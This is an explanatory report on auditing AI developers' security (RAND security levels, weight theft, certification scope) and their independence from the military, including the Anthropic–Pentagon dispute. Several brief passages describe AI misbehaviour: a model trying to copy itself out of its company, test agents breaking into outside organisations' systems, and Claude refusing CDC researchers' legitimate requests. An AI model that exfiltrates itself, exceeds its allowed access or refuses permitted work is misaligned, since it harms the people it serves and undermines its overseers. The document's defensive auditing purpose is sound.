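The weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs very little by comparison. But weights are easier to guard than most secrets, because they take up terabytes and few people need to read them in full. If the storage system's only outbound connection carries 1 megabyte per second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.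 The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such limits work well and whether they hinder legitimate use.

Training methods are much harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. It recommends compartmentalization, so that each person sees only what their work requires. Inspectors can check how many employees can open the documents that describe a method, although they can't count copies of the method itself.

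An attacker who gets into the research systems might tamper with a model instead of stealing it, for instance by adding harmful examples to the training data. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so inspectors have to check for tampering separately. Customer data, such as prompts and uploaded files, also needs protection, and companies tend to have the most experience protecting it.

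Attackers range from amateurs and criminal gangs to the intelligence services of large states. Employees are a special case because they already have access to the company's buildings and systems. A model could also try to copy itself out of the company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats this as something security should prevent, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its security levels for it.

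### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They generally placed each defence at the lowest security level where the attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

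| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Some of what an inspector would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
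| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that claims only SL2 is therefore not claiming that it could stop an employee from stealing the weights.

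Inspectors also need to check that the security layers are independent. If the same administrator can switch off two of them, a thief who steals that administrator's credentials can get past both.

The levels are based on expert judgment, not measured rates of break-ins, and the experts agreed much less about the top levels than the bottom ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens.

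RAND says its lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". An inspector can use them to find gaps, but shouldn't declare that a company has reached SL3 just because it has adopted every measure listed. It might still have a forgotten backup that anyone could copy. A company that lacks some of the measures might also achieve the same protection in another way.

### Where Google and Anthropic place themselves

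Google recommends a security level for each of its danger thresholds. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This is Google's own category, made up of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

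Google follows the goals of RAND's security levels without adopting their lists of measures. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. If every developer's policy allowed this, they could all have weak security and still comply with their own policies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or dramatically accelerate AI research. For acceleration, Google recommends level 3, though it defines the threshold differently. If Ajeya Cotra of METR is right, Anthropic may already have crossed its own acceleration threshold. But having weaker security than SL4 wouldn't break its policy, because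 Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims for its current models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but gives no RAND level. Its main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version has redactions, partly to avoid helping attackers. Inspectors should ask for the full list and find out which items the company expects to leave until last, since it could complete a strong majority without doing the hardest ones.

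These documents mostly set targets, so an outsider can't tell from them how secure either company is now. The Illinois Act doesn't make this clear either, because it sets no minimum level of security.

### Going through the checks

As with release decisions, inspectors should build their own list of what to examine and draw their own samples. The table lists the main evidence for each check and the most common way that evidence misleads.

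| Check | Evidence to ask for | How it usually misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights | An inventory of every copy, and permissions exported from the storage systems | It leaves out backups, automated accounts and administrators who can give themselves access |
| Granting and removing access | Signed approvals, and a list of leavers to compare with active accounts | Closing someone's main account leaves another login working |
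| Physical sites | Door records, device searches and an unannounced visit | The company shows its best site |
| Suppliers | Contracts, a list of what each supplier can reach, and independent test results | Suppliers fill in questionnaires about themselves |
| Staff vetting | Vetting files for a sample of people with sensitive access | A check at hiring misses later debts or threats |
| Logs | Raw records, and a planted event to see who notices | They cover only the official route to the weights |
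| Intrusion tests | Full reports, the testers' instructions and proof of repairs | The company put its weakest systems off limits |
| Incident records | The incident list, compared with help-desk tickets and repair records | A short list may mean that nobody detected the incidents |

**Copies and access.** Inspectors first list every copy of the model's weights, because strong protection around one copy is useless if a thief can take another. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Inspectors can search the company's storage for files about as large as the model, but this would miss a copy that somebody had compressed or split.

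Inspectors can also watch an employee with ordinary permissions try to take out a dummy file the same size as the model weights. Using a dummy avoids creating another copy of the real weights that could be lost. If the file gets out, inspectors should find out whether anyone received an alert and how long they took to act on it.

Companies often fail to remove access when people no longer need it. Suppose 40 people left a research team last year, 30 by resigning from the company and ten by moving to other teams. The company shows that it closed the accounts of those who resigned within a day of their departure, but its list of leavers omits the ten who moved. If seven of them can still open the model weights, the company has a serious problem that doesn't appear in its paperwork. Inspectors can find it by listing everyone who has access today and asking why each person needs it.

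**Sites and suppliers.** An inspector at a data centre should check for small devices as well as locked doors. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker take full remote control of a device. If the developer rents the building, the cloud provider may refuse the inspectors entry and offer its own audit report. The inspectors should then record that they relied on the provider for that site.

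The unfiltered contractor traffic at Anthropic also shows how a supplier check can mislead. About 50,000 people had this access, which let them talk to the models but gave them no evident access to the weights. The Next Web reports that outside vendors did the vetting, and that many had no screening capable of stopping even the less sophisticated weapon makers the company worries about. An auditor who asked only whether somebody had vetted these people would have received an accurate "yes" and missed how weak the screening was.

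Vetting can't reliably predict who will take a bribe in two years or give in to a threat against a relative. It can also miss a spy with an excellent record, and RAND's list of attacks includes getting a spy hired. So inspectors should pay more attention to what one person could do alone than to vetting. If copying the model weights takes two people from different teams, a thief needs both to cooperate.

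Logs help only if somebody reads them and the people they record can't edit them. Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff, intruders or models. An inspector would want to know which systems the central records don't yet cover.

**Intrusion tests and incidents.** For SL3, RAND expects the tests to include insider attacks and to be run by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. A report of "no critical findings" means much less if the testers had five days, started from the public internet and were told to leave the training systems alone, so inspectors should read the testers' instructions before the results.

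It also matters what a test covers. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had completed its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming". Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, but these concerned ways to get past its bioweapon filters, so they don't show whether anyone could steal the weights.

A clean incident record is also weak evidence of good security because, according to RAND, most sophisticated intruders go undetected for years. Inspectors should ask about near misses, such as an employee uploading part of a model to the wrong storage account, and how staff found them. They also need a clear definition of an incident. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts both the unauthorized removal of a model's weights and their deliberate, malicious modification as critical safety incidents, which is a sensible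 minimum.

**Test environments.** In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into outside organisations' systems, so inspectors should audit test environments as carefully as the systems that store model weights. They can check which outside addresses an agent could reach and whether an employee could start an agent without the usual monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

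### What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates cover

A developer that wants to show it is secure often starts with a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. These are useful, but they cover less than many customers assume.

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over a particular system. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The company writes the description of the system and can leave a supplier's controls out of it, provided it says so.

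ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an outside body found that the company has a working system for identifying security risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent standard for managing AI, including its effects on people. Neither certificate means that anyone tested a model for dangerous abilities or tried to steal its weights.

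In all three cases the company proposes what the audit will cover. The auditor can object if the description is misleading, but the scope can be narrow if it is described honestly. A narrow scope can be reasonable, since a company might want to certify the one product its customers use before the rest. Desai warns that when major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

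Suppose a developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has this scope: "Information security management for the Assistant app and customer API, operated from the San Francisco office." An inspector could read it as follows:

- "Assistant app and customer API" probably covers customers' accounts and conversations. It may also cover the copy of the weights that answers their questions, but the inspector has to confirm this in the company's list of assets. It doesn't mention training or research.
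- "Operated from the San Francisco office" names an office, while the weights are probably in data centres elsewhere. The inspector should ask which of those the auditors examined, and whether a cloud provider's own certificate covers the others.
- "Information security management" means that the auditors looked at how the company handles its risks. They may have seen a rule for approving access to the weights without checking who could actually copy them.

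The inspector would then read the Statement of Applicability, in which the company lists the ISO controls it applies and explains any it leaves out, and compare it with the inventory of copies. If there are copies in the customer service cluster, the training cluster, a backup store, a testing environment and a partner's data centre, but only the customer service cluster falls within the scope, the certificate would still be valid even though the auditors never looked at the other four.

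A Type 2 report also covers only a set period, so one for January to June can't show how the company protected a model that it finished training in August.

Certificates can still save inspectors work. If a recent SOC 2 report covers how the company removes the accounts of departing staff, inspectors can read the auditor's tests and repeat a few instead of starting again. They need the full report to do this, including any exceptions the auditor found.

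Desai describes a new offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs SOC 2 examinations with certification to a standard called AIUC-1. The standard adds technical tests of AI agents, which are repeated every quarter. The combination should show more about how agents behave than a SOC 2 report alone. Whether it shows anything about the weights again depends on the scope.

### When protection needs help from the state

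RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible", and that implementing all its measures would likely require help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think some of the strongest protections for training methods might need government support and years of preparation.

A government can tell an AI developer how foreign spies operate, and it has long experience vetting people and protecting buildings. RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

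*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI laboratories, government partners and security experts, sets out requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as special facilities and hardware. A later version will show how the requirements relate to Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department security baseline. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, researchers who worked on RAND's security levels propose a national effort to reach SL5.

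The state could gain influence over the company by protecting it, which makes an audit difficult. Suppose everyone who works with the weights needs a government security clearance. An official who dislikes the head of safety could have her clearance withdrawn, and she would in practice lose her job without the government giving the company an order. An agency that guards the data centre could refuse to let people in. If the company had no other way to meet its security commitments, even a hint that the government might stop helping would put pressure on it.

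RAND's security levels don't address the threat from a developer's own government well, because most of the analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country stealing the weights in secret. RAND acknowledges that a company will have a much harder time defending itself if its own country's intelligence services have a history of conducting operations at home. A developer could therefore have excellent protection against foreign spies but very little against its own government.

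Refusing all help would be a mistake, since a foreign military that stole the weights could ignore the company's rules. Some help carries little risk to independence. If an agency warns a developer about a new kind of attack, the developer can act on the warning without giving up any say over its models. The risk is greater when the help gives the agency the keys to the weights or the final say over who may work at the company.

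Inspectors should ask for the agreement behind each kind of help and check:

- whether it comes from a civilian agency, an intelligence service or the defence ministry;
- whether officials can open, copy or switch off any system;
- who decides on clearances, and whether an employee can appeal;
- whether the agreement gives the agency a say over releases, customers or what the company publishes;
- how long the company would need to replace the help if the agency withdrew it.

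Some controls protect against both thieves and officials. For its most advanced capability threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would limit even a chief executive's ability to get around the company's rules on using AI. If moving the weights requires approval from several people and the board sees a record of it, a general can't obtain a copy by quietly asking the chief executive. A legal order could still force all of them to comply.

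The inspectors should report on security and independence separately, because the same arrangement can strengthen one and weaken the other. If an agency holds a key to the weights, the inspectors should disclose that the agency has access, even if nobody has ever used the key.

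## What counts as military control of an AI developer

An AI developer is under military control when armed forces or a defence ministry have the power to decide what it builds, releases, refuses or discloses. Selling to an army or depending on its money doesn't meet that definition, though dependence can lead to control. A developer that accepts a defence agency's help with security gives the agency some influence, but may still make all its important decisions itself.

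Imagine three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that sell models to the same army. Alder gets 2 percent of its revenue from the army and could drop the contract at any time. Birch gets 60 percent, so its managers will hesitate to refuse the army anything, even if nobody threatens them. Cedar gets only 2 percent, but its contract lets a general postpone any new model for a year. The army is just a customer of Alder's, while Birch depends on it and Cedar is under its control, at least over releases. An inspector who looked only at the accounts would think Alder and Cedar were in the same position.

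It also matters whether the army controls the company or only its own copy of a model. When the army uses Alder's model to plan air strikes, it is deciding how to use something it bought, but if it can make Alder retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests, it is deciding what Alder builds.

### Channels of control

Armed forces could gain power over a developer in at least seven ways.

| Channel | How it could give the military control | Observable sign |
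|---|---|---|
| Ownership and votes | A defence ministry or its investment fund holds enough shares, or one special share with a veto | Special voting rights in the share register or shareholder agreements |
| Board seats and staff | The ministry picks a director, or serving officers hold senior posts | Appointment rights in the bylaws; managers whom the ministry still pays |
| Revenue | The company can't afford to lose the ministry's business | The cash left if every military customer stopped paying |
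| Contract terms | A clause gives the ministry a say over releases, refusals or publications | Approval rights, exclusivity or a duty to retrain models on request |
| Legal compulsion | Officials order the company to supply something or keep quiet about it | A written order, or a decision that changed soon after a threat |
| Secret programmes | Cleared staff take instructions that their own managers can't see | Staff, rooms or computing time for which the board can't account |
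| Command of computing sites | Officers control the building, the power supply or the administrator accounts | A list of who can enter the site and switch off the machines |

The military's share of a developer's sales can understate how much the developer depends on the military. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $1 billion, including $100 million from a defence ministry, and costs of $950 million. The ministry accounts for only 10 percent of sales, but losing its business would turn the developer's $50 million profit into a $50 million loss unless the developer cut costs. Inspectors should also count sales through other contractors, because a developer can earn a lot from an army without contracting with it directly.

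Legal compulsion is harder to classify, because nearly every government can force companies to help with national defence. In the United States, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. If inspectors counted every power a government might use, no developer would be independent. It seems better to report such laws separately, as a condition that all developers in a country share, and to count them as control once an order, or the threat of one, has changed what a particular company does.

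### How existing law defines control

The most useful legal model is the US test for companies that handle classified information. The government won't clear a company that is under "foreign ownership, control, or influence" (FOCI) unless the company takes steps to counter the influence. The federal regulation *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, published in the eCFR, defines a US company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its performance of a classified contract. The power can come from shares, contracts, influence over who joins the board, or similar means, and it counts even if the foreign interest isn't using it.

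The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) requires companies to declare any foreign person who owns 5 percent or more of a class of shares, sits on the governing body or holds a management position, as well as foreign debts, contracts and side letters. They must also say whether any single foreign person supplied 5 percent or more of their revenue or net income in the last fiscal year, and whether foreign persons together supplied 15 percent or more. Reaching these percentages doesn't prove control, but a company that answers yes must provide supporting documents. An inspector could reuse most of these questions by replacing "foreign person" with "armed force or defence ministry".

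The remedies for foreign influence could also be adapted to military influence. A company under foreign influence can put its classified work in a separate unit, give independent directors special oversight duties, amend its contracts or find other sources of income. A foreign owner may have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens with no previous connection to it or the company.

However, the test would miss the Pentagon's influence over an American developer, because the Pentagon isn't foreign. The remedies could even add to that influence, since the government's security agency, which for defence contractors is normally part of the Defense Department, must approve the people who cast the foreign owner's votes. The test also covers only classified work. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) describes a plan to extend the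 requirements to unclassified defence contracts worth more than $5 million, with an exemption for commercial products and services. A developer that sold the military its ordinary commercial model might well be exempt.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies uses a much broader test. Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and meet either of two conditions. The first is that the People's Liberation Army, or another body under China's Central Military Commission, owns or controls the company, or the company acts as its agent, even unofficially. (Congress has since added other Chinese state bodies.) The second is that the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry, which it can be by holding a military production licence, working in a military-civil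 fusion zone, advertising on a military procurement platform or having a research partnership with the industry ministry.

The ownership condition is close to a definition of control, and it usefully includes unofficial agents, but the "contributor" condition mostly identifies cooperation. If China had an equivalent law, an American developer with a security clearance and a Pentagon research contract would probably qualify as a military company even if it refused half of the Pentagon's requests. The test could also miss a company with no documented military links whose founder changes a release date after a call from a general.

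Export controls use a third definition, based on what a buyer does. Under section 744.21 of the US Export Administration Regulations, a "military end user" is a country's armed services, national guard, national police or government intelligence organisations, or anyone whose actions or functions are intended to support military end uses. Those uses include building military items into a product and helping to operate, maintain or develop such items. The rule restricts exports to China and a few other countries.

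This definition is useful for finding military work that a company describes as civilian, but not for identifying who makes the company's decisions. For example, an independent developer that helped an air force maintain its fighter jets could be a military end user, while a developer that a defence ministry had forbidden to publish its safety research might not be one if all its products were for hospitals.

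### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The fullest public record of a defence ministry trying to change an AI developer's rules comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts in the California case were undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

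American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery.

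In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services.

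The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he notes is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the disagreement was mainly about whether a supplier could set limits beyond those in the law.

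Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He warned that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

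On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations, under two different statutes, followed on 3 March. The main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had become increasingly hostile in the press. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

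### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so inspectors should not rely on his description any more than on Altman's.

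Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers never raised such concerns. Under his January order, any developer signing a new contract should have had to accept "any lawful use" unless it obtained an exception. A contract with that clause can still include prohibitions, but a prohibition that only repeats the law gives the developer no extra say. The department would still decide, at least initially, what the law allowed. Inspectors would therefore need the exact wording to tell whether a developer had kept any decision for itself.

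### The two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The statute in her case, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the government's threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

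The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. The judges voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude within the meaning of the statute by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

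The courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says two episodes helped persuade the Washington majority that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and, according to the government, Anthropic had objected that a proposed operation would breach its terms of use. Lin had given both episodes little weight. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

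The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the supply chain act also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe.

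Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation and the related measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

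### Which channels the Pentagon used

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon first tried to change the contract, then threatened to compel the company by law, and finally put its revenue at risk. Ownership and board seats played no part in the dispute.

Most of the revenue at risk came from customers other than the Pentagon. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that sells very little to the military can still depend heavily on its permission to do business with others. An inspector who asked only the FOCI form's question about revenue would have missed this. Inspectors should also ask how many of the developer's customers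 do defence work and might have to choose between that work and the developer.

The Pentagon did not control Anthropic in February 2026, at least on the two uses in dispute. It demanded that the company allow them, and the company refused. The serious consequences of refusing show that the Pentagon had leverage, which could work better on a smaller developer.

Military control could also work without further orders. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former senior officials warn that the Washington ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The officials were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, so they had reason to stress the danger, but it is plausible. A developer that wants defence contracts might quietly drop a restriction before anyone asks, and inspectors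 would find no order or threat in its files. The majority's reading of "manipulate" extends this pressure from the contract to the model's training.

The break was also less complete than the announcements suggested. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April. Different parts of the same military can evidently have different relationships with one developer, so an inspector should examine each relationship separately.

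### Why independence might matter

One argument for keeping developers independent is that independence restrains abuse of power. A government that wants to spy on its own citizens has traditionally needed thousands of people to do the work, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. If AI can do most of the work, a few officials might be enough. A developer that can refuse is then another party whose cooperation the government needs. This check works only if the government can't easily get an equally good model elsewhere, and it depends on the character of a few executives, who may have ambitions of their own.

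Independence might also reassure rival states. If Chinese officials believe that American generals direct a laboratory, they have reason to treat its next model as a weapon and hurry to match it. American officials would reason the same way about a laboratory in China. Credible evidence that neither laboratory takes military orders could reduce that pressure. But each side knows that the other's government could take control in a crisis, so such evidence would mainly reassure them about the present. It might still be valuable if officials could detect a military takeover early enough to respond.

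The third argument concerns safety rules that a commander cannot waive. Commanders have to weigh a possible malfunction against an enemy who may attack that night, and many would understandably skip a test that takes three weeks. Someone outside the chain of command can keep to a rule that was made without that time pressure. Amodei's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was partly about safety, since he thought Claude would make mistakes with grave consequences. However, the military has its own safeguards. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and they may know more than Anthropic about the conditions in which soldiers will use it.

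### The case for government authority

The main objection to independence from an elected government is that it also makes the developer independent of the people who elected that government. In a democracy, voters can remove the government, legislators can cut off its money and courts can rule against it, but nobody outside Anthropic elected its directors. If Congress has made some use of AI lawful and the president has ordered it, it seems strange for a software supplier to make the final decision.

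Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, which disagreed with Lin's decision. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of something essential to its missions reserves control over lawful uses.

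That uncertainty could be dangerous. If soldiers rely on a model to identify incoming missiles and it refuses to answer, some of them may die. An executive could also use a private veto for worse reasons than protecting privacy. They might refuse to support the defence of an ally because the company has a large market in the country attacking it, or because they dislike the president.

The strength of this objection depends partly on how many suppliers there are. If five companies sell comparable models and one refuses, the government can buy from another. If only one model can do the job, the refusal begins to look like a veto over policy. But having more suppliers also weakens the opposing argument about restraint, because a refusal doesn't restrain a government that can easily buy elsewhere.

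The form of the restriction also matters. An army that knows before signing that a model won't control weapons on its own can buy something else for that purpose, but it can't plan around an executive who decides case by case. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that the company sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. But if the Pentagon would have had to make such calls during an operation, its complaint about an "approval role" had some basis. A fixed written limit, with time to switch suppliers, preserves the company's independence without putting its executives in the chain of command.

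Lin and Thayer agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Thayer thinks a company may refuse to supply it. They differ on whether the government may treat a company as a security risk for wanting to attach conditions to its sales. Inspectors don't have to settle that, because people who think elected leaders should direct the most powerful AI systems and people who fear it both need to know whether those leaders do.

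### A four-step scale

Inspectors could report their finding on a scale with four steps.

| Step | What the inspectors would find |
|---|---|
| No military work | The company does no sales, research or other work for armed forces, either directly or through contractors |
| Military customer | The company does military work, but could lose it, and the military's goodwill, without having to give up its own rules |
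| Dependent supplier | The company could not survive, or could not keep its own rules, if the military withdrew its purchases, permissions or facilities |
| Directed by the military | Armed forces or a defence ministry can decide at least some of what the company builds, releases, refuses or discloses |

The top step should include powers that nobody has used yet, as the FOCI rule does, but only if they apply specifically to the audited company. Cedar's contract would put it on the top step even if no general had ever postponed a model. National laws that apply to every developer would put a company there only after officials had used them to change a decision. Inspectors should also say which decisions the military can make, because having to delay a release on request is different from having to build whatever an officer orders.

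The line between a company that sells to a military and one that depends on it will always be somewhat arbitrary, so the inspectors should set it before they see the accounts. They might ask whether the company could pay its bills for a year without revenue from the military or from civilian customers who would leave if the defence ministry told them to. They should answer separately for each armed force the company deals with, since a developer could be independent of its own country's military but dependent on another's.

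Anthropic's case shows that this line can be hard to draw. In February 2026, its contract alone would have made it a company with a military customer. It kept its two prohibitions when it lost the Pentagon's goodwill, which also suggests that classification. But Lin found that the government's measures threatened to cripple the company, and a court blocked the broadest of them before it became clear whether Anthropic would have kept the prohibitions under that pressure.

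## Testing a claim of independence from the military

There appears to be no published audit of whether an AI developer is independent of the military, so any procedure for one is untested.

Journalists have come closest to collecting the evidence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept, an American news site, sued to obtain. Inspectors with a good access agreement wouldn't need to sue, but they should still check government records, because a contract that appears there but not in the company's own index is itself a finding.

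### Owners and contracts

Inspectors start with everyone who holds shares, special voting rights or debt that can turn into shares. They trace each holding up through companies and funds until they reach a living person or a public body.

An investor's share of a developer's profits can understate its control. Suppose a holding company has 30 percent of a developer's votes, and a defence ministry's investment fund owns 60 percent of the holding company. Multiplying the two gives the fund an 18 percent share of the developer's profits. But the fund can appoint the holding company's directors, so it controls all 30 percent of the votes. Small holdings can also add up. If four funds have 4 percent each and one manager votes for all of them, that manager controls 16 percent of the votes. If some chains of ownership end in countries with secret company registers, the report should give the percentage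 of votes that the inspectors couldn't trace.

The inspectors then read every defence contract in full, including amendments and side letters, for rights to direct the company or override its decisions. Many clauses that sound alarming have an ordinary purpose, so the inspectors have to check what each one allows the military to do.

| Clause | Ordinary purpose | When it gives the military control |
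|---|---|---|
| Acceptance testing | The army checks what it is buying | The army can also hold back the release to other customers |
| Low refusal rate | The model answers routine military questions | The company must retrain its general model until the army is satisfied |
| Review before publication | Secrets stay out of research papers | The review covers research that the army didn't pay for |
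| Priority service | The system keeps running in an emergency | The army can take computing time from any other project |
| Approval of staff | Only vetted people work on the contract | The army can reject managers elsewhere in the company |

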